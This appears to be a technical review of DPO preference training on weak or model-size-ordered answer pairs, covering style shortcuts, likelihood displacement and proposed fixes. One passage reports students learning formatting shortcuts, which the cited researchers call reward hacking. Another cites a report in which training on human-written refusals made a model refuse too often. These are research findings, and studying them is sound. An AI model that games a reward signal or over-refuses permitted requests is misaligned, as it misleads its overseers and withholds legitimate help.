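The student did better than its teacher in all nine rows. The clearest case is Anthropic Helpful, where the teacher contradicted the original labels in about 30% of test pairs. A student trained on that teacher's labels still agreed with the original labels as often as a student trained on the original labels. Part of the reason may be that the original labels are noisy too. Anthropic Helpful is part of HH-RLHF, and if a quarter of its labels really are wrong, even a perfect reward model would agree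 with only 75% of them.

Le and colleagues stress that success on the training dataset can hide failure on others. Scores do fall sharply on unfamiliar datasets, and a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 is hardly better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, but weak labels explain only a small part of the average drop. Across both model families they tested and all six datasets, which also cover harmlessness, students trained on weak labels scored on average 6.37 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model trained on that dataset's own labels. Students trained on the original labels of a different dataset were already 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels account for only 1.15 points. They lowered scores on the familiar dataset by about the same amount, 1.01 points. The effect varies widely, however, and weak labels lowered the score by 6.6 points when students trained on HelpSteer3 were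 tested on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchor, which penalises the student when its internal representation of an answer moves away from the original pretrained model's. Anchor reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. In the move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, it raised the Llama student's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, level with training on the original labels. It failed in the same move with Qwen3 models, where the student reached 56.8%, below its much smaller teacher's 59.4%. The Qwen3 student trained on the original labels reached 58.4%, also below the teacher, so correcting the labels would not have solved the problem.

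## Shortcuts that separate chosen from rejected answers

A preference dataset can teach the student a shortcut even if every label is correct. If the chosen answers solve more problems but also use more bold type, the DPO loss falls whether the student learns to solve the problems or to use bold type, and using bold type is probably easier to learn.

Curci and colleagues argue that pairs ordered by model size are especially prone to this problem, because the same larger model writes every chosen answer and the same smaller model writes every rejected one. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing therefore also separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

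### How well one feature predicts the label

Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected answers. Now imagine a classifier that sees only this feature. If just one answer in a pair has bullet points, it picks that answer as the chosen one. If both or neither have them, it guesses. When the two models write independently, its accuracy is

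$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If bullet points are more common in the rejected answers, the classifier picks the answer without them. The general formula is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With bullet points in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers, only the chosen answer has them in 64% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 4%. The classifier guesses on the remaining 32% and gets half of those right, so its accuracy is 64% plus 16%, or 80%. It knows nothing about which answer is better. (The formula holds even without independence, because $p_c-p_r$ always equals the share of pairs where only the chosen answer has the feature minus the share where only the rejected one does.)

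Unlike random labelling errors, this difference does not average out with more data, because the two models consistently use the feature at different rates. Several features together also identify the chosen answer more reliably than one. When only one answer has bullet points, the odds are 16 to 1 that it is the chosen one. If a second, unrelated feature has the same rates and also appears only in that answer, the odds are 256 to 1.

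An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its programming answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of mathematics and programming prompts, each model uses bullet points half the time and the formula gives 50%. But the student also receives the prompt, so it can learn to favor bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in programming, and identify the chosen answer 80% of the time in both subjects.

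### Why poor chosen answers raise the risk

In the log-linear model, the first DPO step changes a feature's weight in proportion to $p_c-p_r$, whether the feature is correctness or bullet points. The correctness gap in Sun and colleagues' search pairs is about 15 points, so a 60-point gap in bullet points would produce a weight change about four times as large.

Poor chosen answers limit the useful difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the generator of the chosen answers solves 20% of the problems, its accuracy can be at most 20 percentage points higher than the other generator's, but their formatting can differ by any amount. When both answers are wrong, one may still be better reasoned, but the student model has to infer this from the text, while a difference in formatting is easy to detect. Once style alone has given the chosen answer a lead of three points in implicit reward,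 only a tenth of the pair's initial weight is left for learning anything else.

A varied pool of generators can weaken the shortcut, because the gap in the formula becomes an average over all the pairings. If the chosen model's rate of using bullet points is 60 percentage points higher than the rejected model's in one pairing, 20 points lower in another and 10 points lower in a third, the average gap is 10 points and the classifier's accuracy falls to 55%. The habits have to vary within each subject, or the student can still learn a separate rule for each subject. A pool also cannot remove a habit that most stronger models share, such as writing longer answers.

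### Single pairs against a judged dataset

Curci and colleagues tested the argument by modifying the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. In the original data, several models had written the answers and a judge had ranked them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but had two models from one family write new answers, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained each student for 1,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs.

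They first used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as generators and trained six instruction-tuned students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. The judged data raised the average over seven benchmarks for all six students, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The single-pair data raised it for three and lowered it for the other three, with changes ranging from −3.0 to +1.6 points.

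They then tried four more pairs on four of these students, and all five pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT itself, in case the prompts suited only that model. The table shows how often the chosen answer was longer, the median difference in length, and the change in benchmark scores. The OLMo column averages four benchmarks, and the last column averages seven.

| Training data | Chosen longer (%) | Median difference (characters) | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Mean of four other students |
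|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, many models | 55.3 | +64 | +4.80 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7 | +510 | +0.46 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5 | +524 | +0.67 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0 | +723 | −0.53 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7 | 0 | −0.88 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8 | −8 | −0.44 | +1.0 |
| Average of the five pairs | | | −0.14 | +0.4 |

The judged data did far better in both columns. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the average gain of 4.80 points became a loss of 0.14, so unsuitable prompts cannot be the reason.

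### Are length and style to blame?

Length alone doesn't explain the failures. The chosen and rejected answers in the OLMo 2 pairs were almost the same length, yet training on them lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score. Training on the Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly, even though the chosen answers were much longer than the rejected ones.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked for differences in style. They recorded eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as boxed results, bold text, bullet points and hash signs before the final answer, and trained a logistic regression classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using only these features. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect separation. The classifier reached 83% for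 an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair. For a single yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals the accuracy in the formula above, so a feature that appeared 66 percentage points more often in one set of answers than in the other would also give 83%.

These figures cover only mathematics answers from two pairs of generators. Curci and colleagues did not run the classifier on the judged data, so the chosen and rejected answers in that data may be almost as easy to separate.

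Curci and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts during training. Students gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward about 27 percentage points more often with single-pair data than with judged data, but their benchmark scores were no better. They call this reward hacking, assuming that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both datasets. But they had replaced all the answers, so the gap may have differed, and a wider gap would also make pairs easier to rank.

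A feature that predicts which answer raters chose doesn't always show up in what the trained model writes. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, studied MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. When the two answers differed clearly in length, raters preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. When only one answer used Markdown formatting, they preferred it about as often. DPO made the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 96 tokens longer, but it raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The model's implicit rewards did pick up some of the preference for Markdown.

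Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings shows that DPO can exaggerate a difference in style, but not that such a difference lowers scores on other tasks. Proving that would require changing the style of the answers while keeping their content, which Curci and colleagues consider impractical for a large and varied dataset. They tested the link only indirectly, by adding generators.

### More generators without a judge

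In their main test, Curci and colleagues used nine models to write the answers and sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test. Each pair contained answers from two different tiers, and the answer from the higher tier was the chosen one. They also tried a smaller mix of the models from the earlier experiments, still ordered by size. The table shows the change in each student's average over seven benchmarks.

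| Student | Single pairs, average | Best single pair | Earlier models, mixed | Nine models | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine models worked better than using the average single pair for three of the four students, but better than the best single pair for only two. Nearly all the benefit was in following instructions. On IFEval, the four students gained an average of 6.6 points with nine models and 1.5 with single pairs. On the other six benchmarks, they gained about 0.1 points with nine models and 0.2 with single pairs.

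How the answers were ranked may explain this pattern better than the variety of generators does. Because IFEval scores helped to set the tiers, the data favoured answers from models that follow instructions well. Models in the top tier score 71% to 77% on IFEval, and those in the bottom tier score 16% to 47%. Training on such a wide gap could improve the students' instruction following even if it did nothing about shortcuts.

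In the nine-model data, too, which models wrote the two answers determines the label, because the higher-tier model's answer was always chosen. Middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected answers, which makes a single feature a less reliable guide to the label, but a student that could recognise all nine models could still label every pair correctly. Recognising the models is no longer enough when a judge picks the chosen answer and sometimes prefers the weaker model's. A cleaner test would change only the number of model families, keeping the ordering rule the same and the quality gap similar.

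### Why the pairs of Geng and colleagues worked

Geng and colleagues found that training on pairs from two fixed generators worked as well as training on the judged Tülu 3 data, so the number of generators alone doesn't explain the failures. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six instruction-tuned models |
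| Prompts | From the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data | From the preference data for the 1B OLMo 2 model |
| Generators | Small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models | Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models, up to 32B |
| Sampling | Most probable token at each step | Slightly random, with cut-off answers removed |
| Loss | DPO divided by answer length, $\beta$ of 5 or 10 | The same |
| Batch size | 32 | 128 |
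| Choice of final model | Best of five seeds for the main result | Best settings on separate questions |

The loss cannot explain the different results, since both groups used the same one. The closest comparison is between the two OLMo students. The 7B student did as well when Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones as it did with its judged data, while the 1B student gained almost nothing from any of the five other pairs of generators. Training the 1B student on the Qwen 2.5 pair would show whether the student or the generators account for the difference, but neither group ran that experiment.

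One possible cause is that many of the rejected answers were too good. OLMo2-1B-SFT solves 51.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 67.5% for OLMo 2 1B Instruct and 79.5% for Gemma 2 9B. The two stronger models wrote the rejected answers in all three pairs that lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score. Geng and colleagues' student also got worse when both answers came from much stronger models. But the four other students did best when OLMo 2 32B's answers were chosen over OLMo 2 1B's, so this explanation doesn't fit every case. The GSM8K scores do show that the chosen answers in these failures were not poor by the student's standard, at least in mathematics.

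The successful pairs also contained possible shortcuts. In the set that preferred Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers to those of the 0.5B model, the chosen answers averaged 777 tokens and the rejected ones 1,318. The chosen answers also had a more varied vocabulary. In the judged Tülu 3 data, both kinds of answer averaged about 440 tokens. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition is useful, so not every shortcut is harmful. Curci and colleagues removed answers that reached their own length limit, which would have removed most such cases.

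Relabelling Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the student's average, which is some evidence that shortcuts did little harm there. The new labels should have weakened any shortcut. GPT-4o changed 19.5% of the labels, and if those changes were unrelated to a style feature that predicted 80% of the old labels, the feature would predict only 68% of the new ones. But GPT-4o may have introduced its own shortcut, since the student trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2.

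Tuning may also account for part of the difference. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged students trained on single-pair data and that $10^{-7}$ frequently worked best. Because $10^{-7}$ was the lowest rate in their first experiments, they later tried lower ones, but they kept the original results for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. They regard the sensitivity to learning rate as a sign of shortcuts, but it also means that some of the early losses might have been smaller at a lower rate.

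### Length control and matched style

Both groups divided each answer's log-probability by its length, which stops long answers from getting a large implicit reward merely by having more tokens. A student can still learn that longer answers are preferred. R-DPO, an earlier method, adds a length correction to the loss, while SamPO computes the implicit rewards from a sample of the tokens to reduce the effect of length.

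Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate how far the raters' bias explains each label. Their loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta(\delta_c-\delta_r)\big)$$

where $u$ is the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward. For length, $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner and 0 otherwise. The student learns $\theta$, the strength of the bias, along with its own weights. With $\theta=0.7$, about the value for Llama-3.1-8B, a pair in which the longer answer won has an initial weight of 0.33 instead of 0.5. If the shorter answer won, the weight is 0.67, because that answer won in spite of the bias.

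The next table compares the methods on MultiPref. The bias column, ideally zero, shows how much more accurately the student's implicit rewards predict new human choices when the answers differ clearly in length than when they don't.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean answer length (tokens) | Remaining length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 310 | – |
| DPO | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 317 | −0.038 |
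| SamPO | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. R-DPO overcorrected, so the student favoured shorter answers. At its published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown to 70%, above the level with ordinary DPO, which shows that correcting one shortcut can strengthen another.

Other tests found limits to length control. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty shortened the answers of a repeatedly trained model by only 1%, and R-DPO shortened them by 6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two existing corrections for reward models often improved accuracy when the better answer was shorter but reduced it when the better answer was longer.

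These corrections could help with pairs ordered by model size, but someone has to name each harmful feature first. Naming authorship as the feature would not work with BA-DPO. Because the larger model wrote every chosen answer, $\theta$ would grow without limit, and authorship would explain all the labels, leaving the student nothing to learn. It is also impossible to tell from the labels whether a feature is a bias or a real advantage. In some pairs that Geng and colleagues inspected, the chosen answer explained its reasoning while the rejected one gave only the result. Removing the preference for length in such pairs could also remove the useful habit of explaining.

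A developer can instead build pairs whose answers match in style. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) does this for a model that plans a character's reply before writing it. The method gives the rejected answer the same plan as the chosen one, so the model can't use the plans to distinguish them. The shared plan cancels in the DPO loss, and only the replies can affect training.

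Having one model write both the chosen and rejected answers removes differences in authorship. *G-Zero* (2026) does this and gives the model a hint when it writes the better answer, although traces of the hint could become a new shortcut. In the safety training described in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), marking human-written refusals as chosen over the student model's own answers made the student refuse too often and forget other skills. Using refusals written by the student avoided both problems. The report attributes these problems to the human refusals' low probability under the student, but their recognisable style may have contributed.

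When the same model writes both answers, a difference in model size no longer makes one better. The developer needs another way to create a quality gap, or a judge that can reliably pick the better answer.

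## When training lowers the probability of both answers

Training on a preference pair can make the student less likely to write the chosen answer. The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so the loss also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the first two numeric columns are log-probabilities.

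| | Chosen | Rejected | Lead in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer gains | −35 | −52 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Both answers lose | −45 | −62 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but the chosen answer has become about 150 times more probable in one and about 150 times less probable in the other.

Probabilities sum to one, so other answers gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected answers lose. This amount is negligible for a single long answer, since a log-probability of −40 means the student would write that exact text about four times in $10^{18}$ attempts. The drop still matters because the same change in the weights can also make similar answers rarer, including ones the student often writes.

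### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The paper's first experiments produced this drop by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Three small models went through a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO training to prefer one token to another. Averaged over ten prompts, the chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in the reported cases. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained, which is harmless.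 When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers $h$, and each token $z$ has its own list $W_z$. The token's score is the product $W_z\cdot h$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO step moves $h$ along $W_c-W_r$, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' lists, so the score of any token changes in proportion to

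$$W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

Suppose that each list has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (−0.5, −1). For every 0.5 points that "Yes" gains, "No" loses 0.5 and "Never" loses 1.75. If the student starts at 70% "No", 20% "Never" and 10% "Yes", and training continues until "Yes" has gained one point, the probabilities become 48%, 1% and 51%. "No" now beats "Never" by 43 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1, so the loss has fallen, but the student's most likely answer is the opposite of the chosen one. (The example leaves out changes to the tokens' own lists, which training also adjusts.)

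In weak pairs, the comparison helps because the answers' shared faults cancel out. Their shared merits also cancel out, and if the rejected answer has more of a merit, training pushes the model away from that merit.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the lists $h$ at all positions in the chosen answer to get $H_c$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_r$. Their CHES score measures how similar the two answers are to the student:

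$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

In one test, researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, from low-scoring groups to high-scoring ones. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the losses.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge ranked refusals above answers that complied. Both models were already fairly cautious, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. In those pairs, a reward model picked the chosen answer. DPO lowered the refusal rate it was meant to raise, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests. The rates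 fell by similar amounts on new requests.

In most pairs, both answers were refusals, so neither was better on the quality that mattered here. Picking the chosen refusal at random gave similar results. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Using up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the rates fell again with more than that, so this fix requires discarding most of the data.

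### Moving away from poor answers and from good ones

Whether displacement harms the student depends on which answers lose probability and which gain it. If a share $\delta$ of the probability moves from answers with average quality $q_{\text{from}}$ to answers with average quality $q_{\text{to}}$, the student's average quality changes by

$$\delta\,(q_{\text{to}}-q_{\text{from}})$$

Lowering the probability of both answers, called displacement, could help when the pair is weak and do harm when it is strong. If both answers are worse than the student's average, the student improves even if the lost probability spreads evenly over everything else it writes. If both are better than its average, the same even spread makes the student worse.

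The probability that both answers lose may even shift towards good answers. In a student that works like a lookup table, a step that lowers the rejected answer's probability raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answers gain the most. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this mode-seeking in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. If the student is usually right, its most likely answer is often better than either answer in a weak pair.

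But a real network can also move the probability to answers that are just as bad. Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment using only pairs in which both answers complied with the unsafe request. The chosen answers became less likely, which should have made refusals more likely, but the refusal rate fell. The probability must have moved to other answers that complied.

Lowering the probability of both answers may be why two Qwen datasets made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. The datasets trained it to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model, and Geng and colleagues observed that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. They conjecture that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than those of the model being trained, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

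The conjecture fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, since two strong models from one family probably write similar answers. But it does not explain why the student improved when trained to prefer the 32B model's answers to the 14B model's, since both of those models are also much stronger than the student. The small quality gap between the largest models is another possible cause, but the two explanations are hard to separate because similar answers tend to be close in quality. One check would be whether the 72B answers also lost probability when paired with 7B answers. Those pairs improved the student, so a similar loss would count against the conjecture.

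### Losses that set the direction

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the loss should take the student's own level into account. If the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6 and the student's own 9, making the chosen answers more probable may make the student worse. They therefore propose two losses, written here with $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers:

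$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_c)+\sigma(\hat r_r),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_c)-\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It is meant for chosen answers that are better than the student's, and APO-down is meant for those that are worse. APO-down's loss has two terms. The first lowers the chosen answer's probability, while the second raises it and lowers the rejected answer's. At the first training step, their effects on the chosen answer cancel out, so APO-down lowers only the rejected answer's probability. Once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one, the second term has less effect, and the first begins to lower the chosen answer's probability too.

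D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Other models wrote the answers in the first dataset, and about 80% of the chosen ones came from models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They tested Llama after each of 18 training passes on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in score in percentage points, averaged over all passes and both editions.

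| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answers compared with the student's | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | Mostly worse | +1.1 | −0.4 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| Student's own answers, ranked by a judge | Slightly better | +1.6 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the student's answer | Better | +0.5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
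| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the student's | Better | −5.7 | −7.4 | −6.2 | +1.6 |

The first and third rows are good evidence that displacement can help or hurt. Lowering the probability of the chosen answers scored about 2.4 points higher than raising it when most of them were worse than the student's, but raising it scored about 8 points higher when they were improved versions of the student's own answers. DPO scored between the two in both cases. On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the implicit rewards, as APO-zero does, then lowered them, as APO-down does.

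The rule for choosing a loss is less reliable in the other rows. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero for the student's own answers. It produced the best single version of the student there, but APO-down did better on average. In the last row, all three preference losses made the student worse even though the chosen answers were strong. They attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between GPT-4 Turbo's answers and the student's. A revision has fewer such differences because it keeps most of the original answer.

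Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO* (a different team from the one behind PLC-DPO), attribute displacement to the rejected answer's dominance of the DPO loss. As that answer becomes rarer, the loss becomes more sensitive to further changes in its probability. Driving the probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, even if the chosen answer has also become very rare. Their bounded DPO replaces the student's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture that includes the reference model's:

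$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

Suppose the chosen answer starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, and training lowers them to 0.04 and 0.001. Their ratio rises from 4 to 40, so the DPO loss falls. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture is still 0.0505, so the ratio in bounded DPO falls from 4 to about 0.8 and the loss rises. In general, the mixture can never be smaller than $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. For the loss to keep falling, the chosen answer must therefore satisfy

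$$\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$$

In the example, the chosen answer's probability cannot fall below 0.2. The proof covers a single pair. In a full dataset, the average loss can fall while some pairs' losses rise, so the probabilities of some chosen answers could still drop below the limit.

This limit is useful when the chosen answers are good. With weak pairs, it also stops the student from moving far from poor answers. For a single pair, the bounded loss is lowest when the student always writes the chosen answer, however poor that answer is.

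### The price of an imitation term

A more common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a number $\alpha$. The total push on the chosen answer's log-probability is then

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)+\alpha$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the imitation term is 20 times as strong as the DPO term at the first step. Its share then grows, because the DPO term shrinks as the student learns the pair while the imitation term stays the same. If the chosen answers are poor, this is close to plain SFT on poor answers. A smaller $\alpha$ weakens the imitation term, but in an example from Cho and colleagues, values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged.

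In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did. Most of the chosen answers were refusals, so imitating them led the student to refuse more often, as intended.

Sun and colleagues used imitation with poor chosen answers. Before training on their search pairs, they removed badly formatted answers from the chosen side but kept them on the rejected side, so the pairs favoured correct formatting. DPO still made the student's formatting worse. Displacement is a likely cause, because correct formatting was common in the chosen answers and probably in many of the rejected ones. Confirming this would require the answers' log-probabilities.

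ORPO, which needs no reference model, preserved the formatting because its imitation term trains the student to reproduce the chosen answers, which the filter had made reliably well formatted. The term also pulled the student, Qwen3-8B, towards searches weaker than its own. Even so, ORPO raised its average search score by 2.2 points, using as chosen answers the same Qwen3-4B answers that had made it worse under SFT. Varying the weight of the imitation term would show whether the gain could have been larger.

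### Poor answers written by the student itself

Equally poor rejected answers may not be equally useful, because lowering the probability of a mistake helps only if the student makes it. Suppose one mistake appears in 20% of the student's answers and another in 0.1%. Making each ten times rarer removes the first mistake from 18% of answers and the second from 0.09%. Rejected answers written by the student contain mistakes it makes, while those from another model may contain mistakes the student rarely makes.

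Tajwar and colleagues made an early case for such on-policy answers. They found that generating new answers during training and lowering the probability of bad answers both helped, and worked best together. In the combined method, the student generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the student to prefer the better ones. New answers helped most when the best answers were ones the student rarely generated. They clearly improved the results in a test that rewarded very short answers, but made little difference when answers of ordinary length earned the most reward.

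The answers in this comparison are not quite equally poor, because the student's answers improve during training while a fixed dataset stays the same. Pan and colleagues note that a common approach, which takes less compute, is to have the student write one batch before training and mix it with existing pairs. This gives up some of the advantage of having answers that improve with the student.

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models on their own answers, reports that EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with this method. When it trained on answers from the smaller aya-3B instead, with everything else unchanged, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. But aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. The researchers conclude that the source of the answers mattered, not their quality. That is plausible, but answers good enough to help a 3B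 model may still be poor for a 9B model.

The results of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues support the same conclusion, but less strongly. With DPO, the student gained 1.6 points on average from its own answers and 1.1 from other models' answers. The other models' answers were also worse, so quality alone could explain the difference.

DPO can almost stop learning from a pair while the student is still extremely unlikely to write the chosen answer. Suppose the student's own answers have log-probabilities around −40 and the chosen answer starts at −100. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected answer's log-probability does not change, raising the chosen answer's to −70 reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.05. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that describe images incorrectly, makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn a chosen answer the reference model would never write. It argues that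 the implicit reward of such an answer goes to infinity and the gradient disappears. But implicit rewards start at zero for every answer with any probability at all, so the pair starts with the same weight as any other.

The weak pairs that improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT came entirely from other models, so on-policy answers are not essential. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on how the quality of sampled answers affects DPO, treats when on-policy answers help as an open question.

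Pairs in which the student wrote both answers carry a higher risk of displacement, because two answers from the same model tend to be alike. In the datasets of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the student's two answers shared about 39% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 18% for answers from other models. Tajwar and colleagues saw both log-probabilities fall when they trained a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from models of different ability, log-probability rose for the chosen answers and fell for the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's more distinct answers and to the larger student. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the models that refused less often after training had also written all their own training answers.
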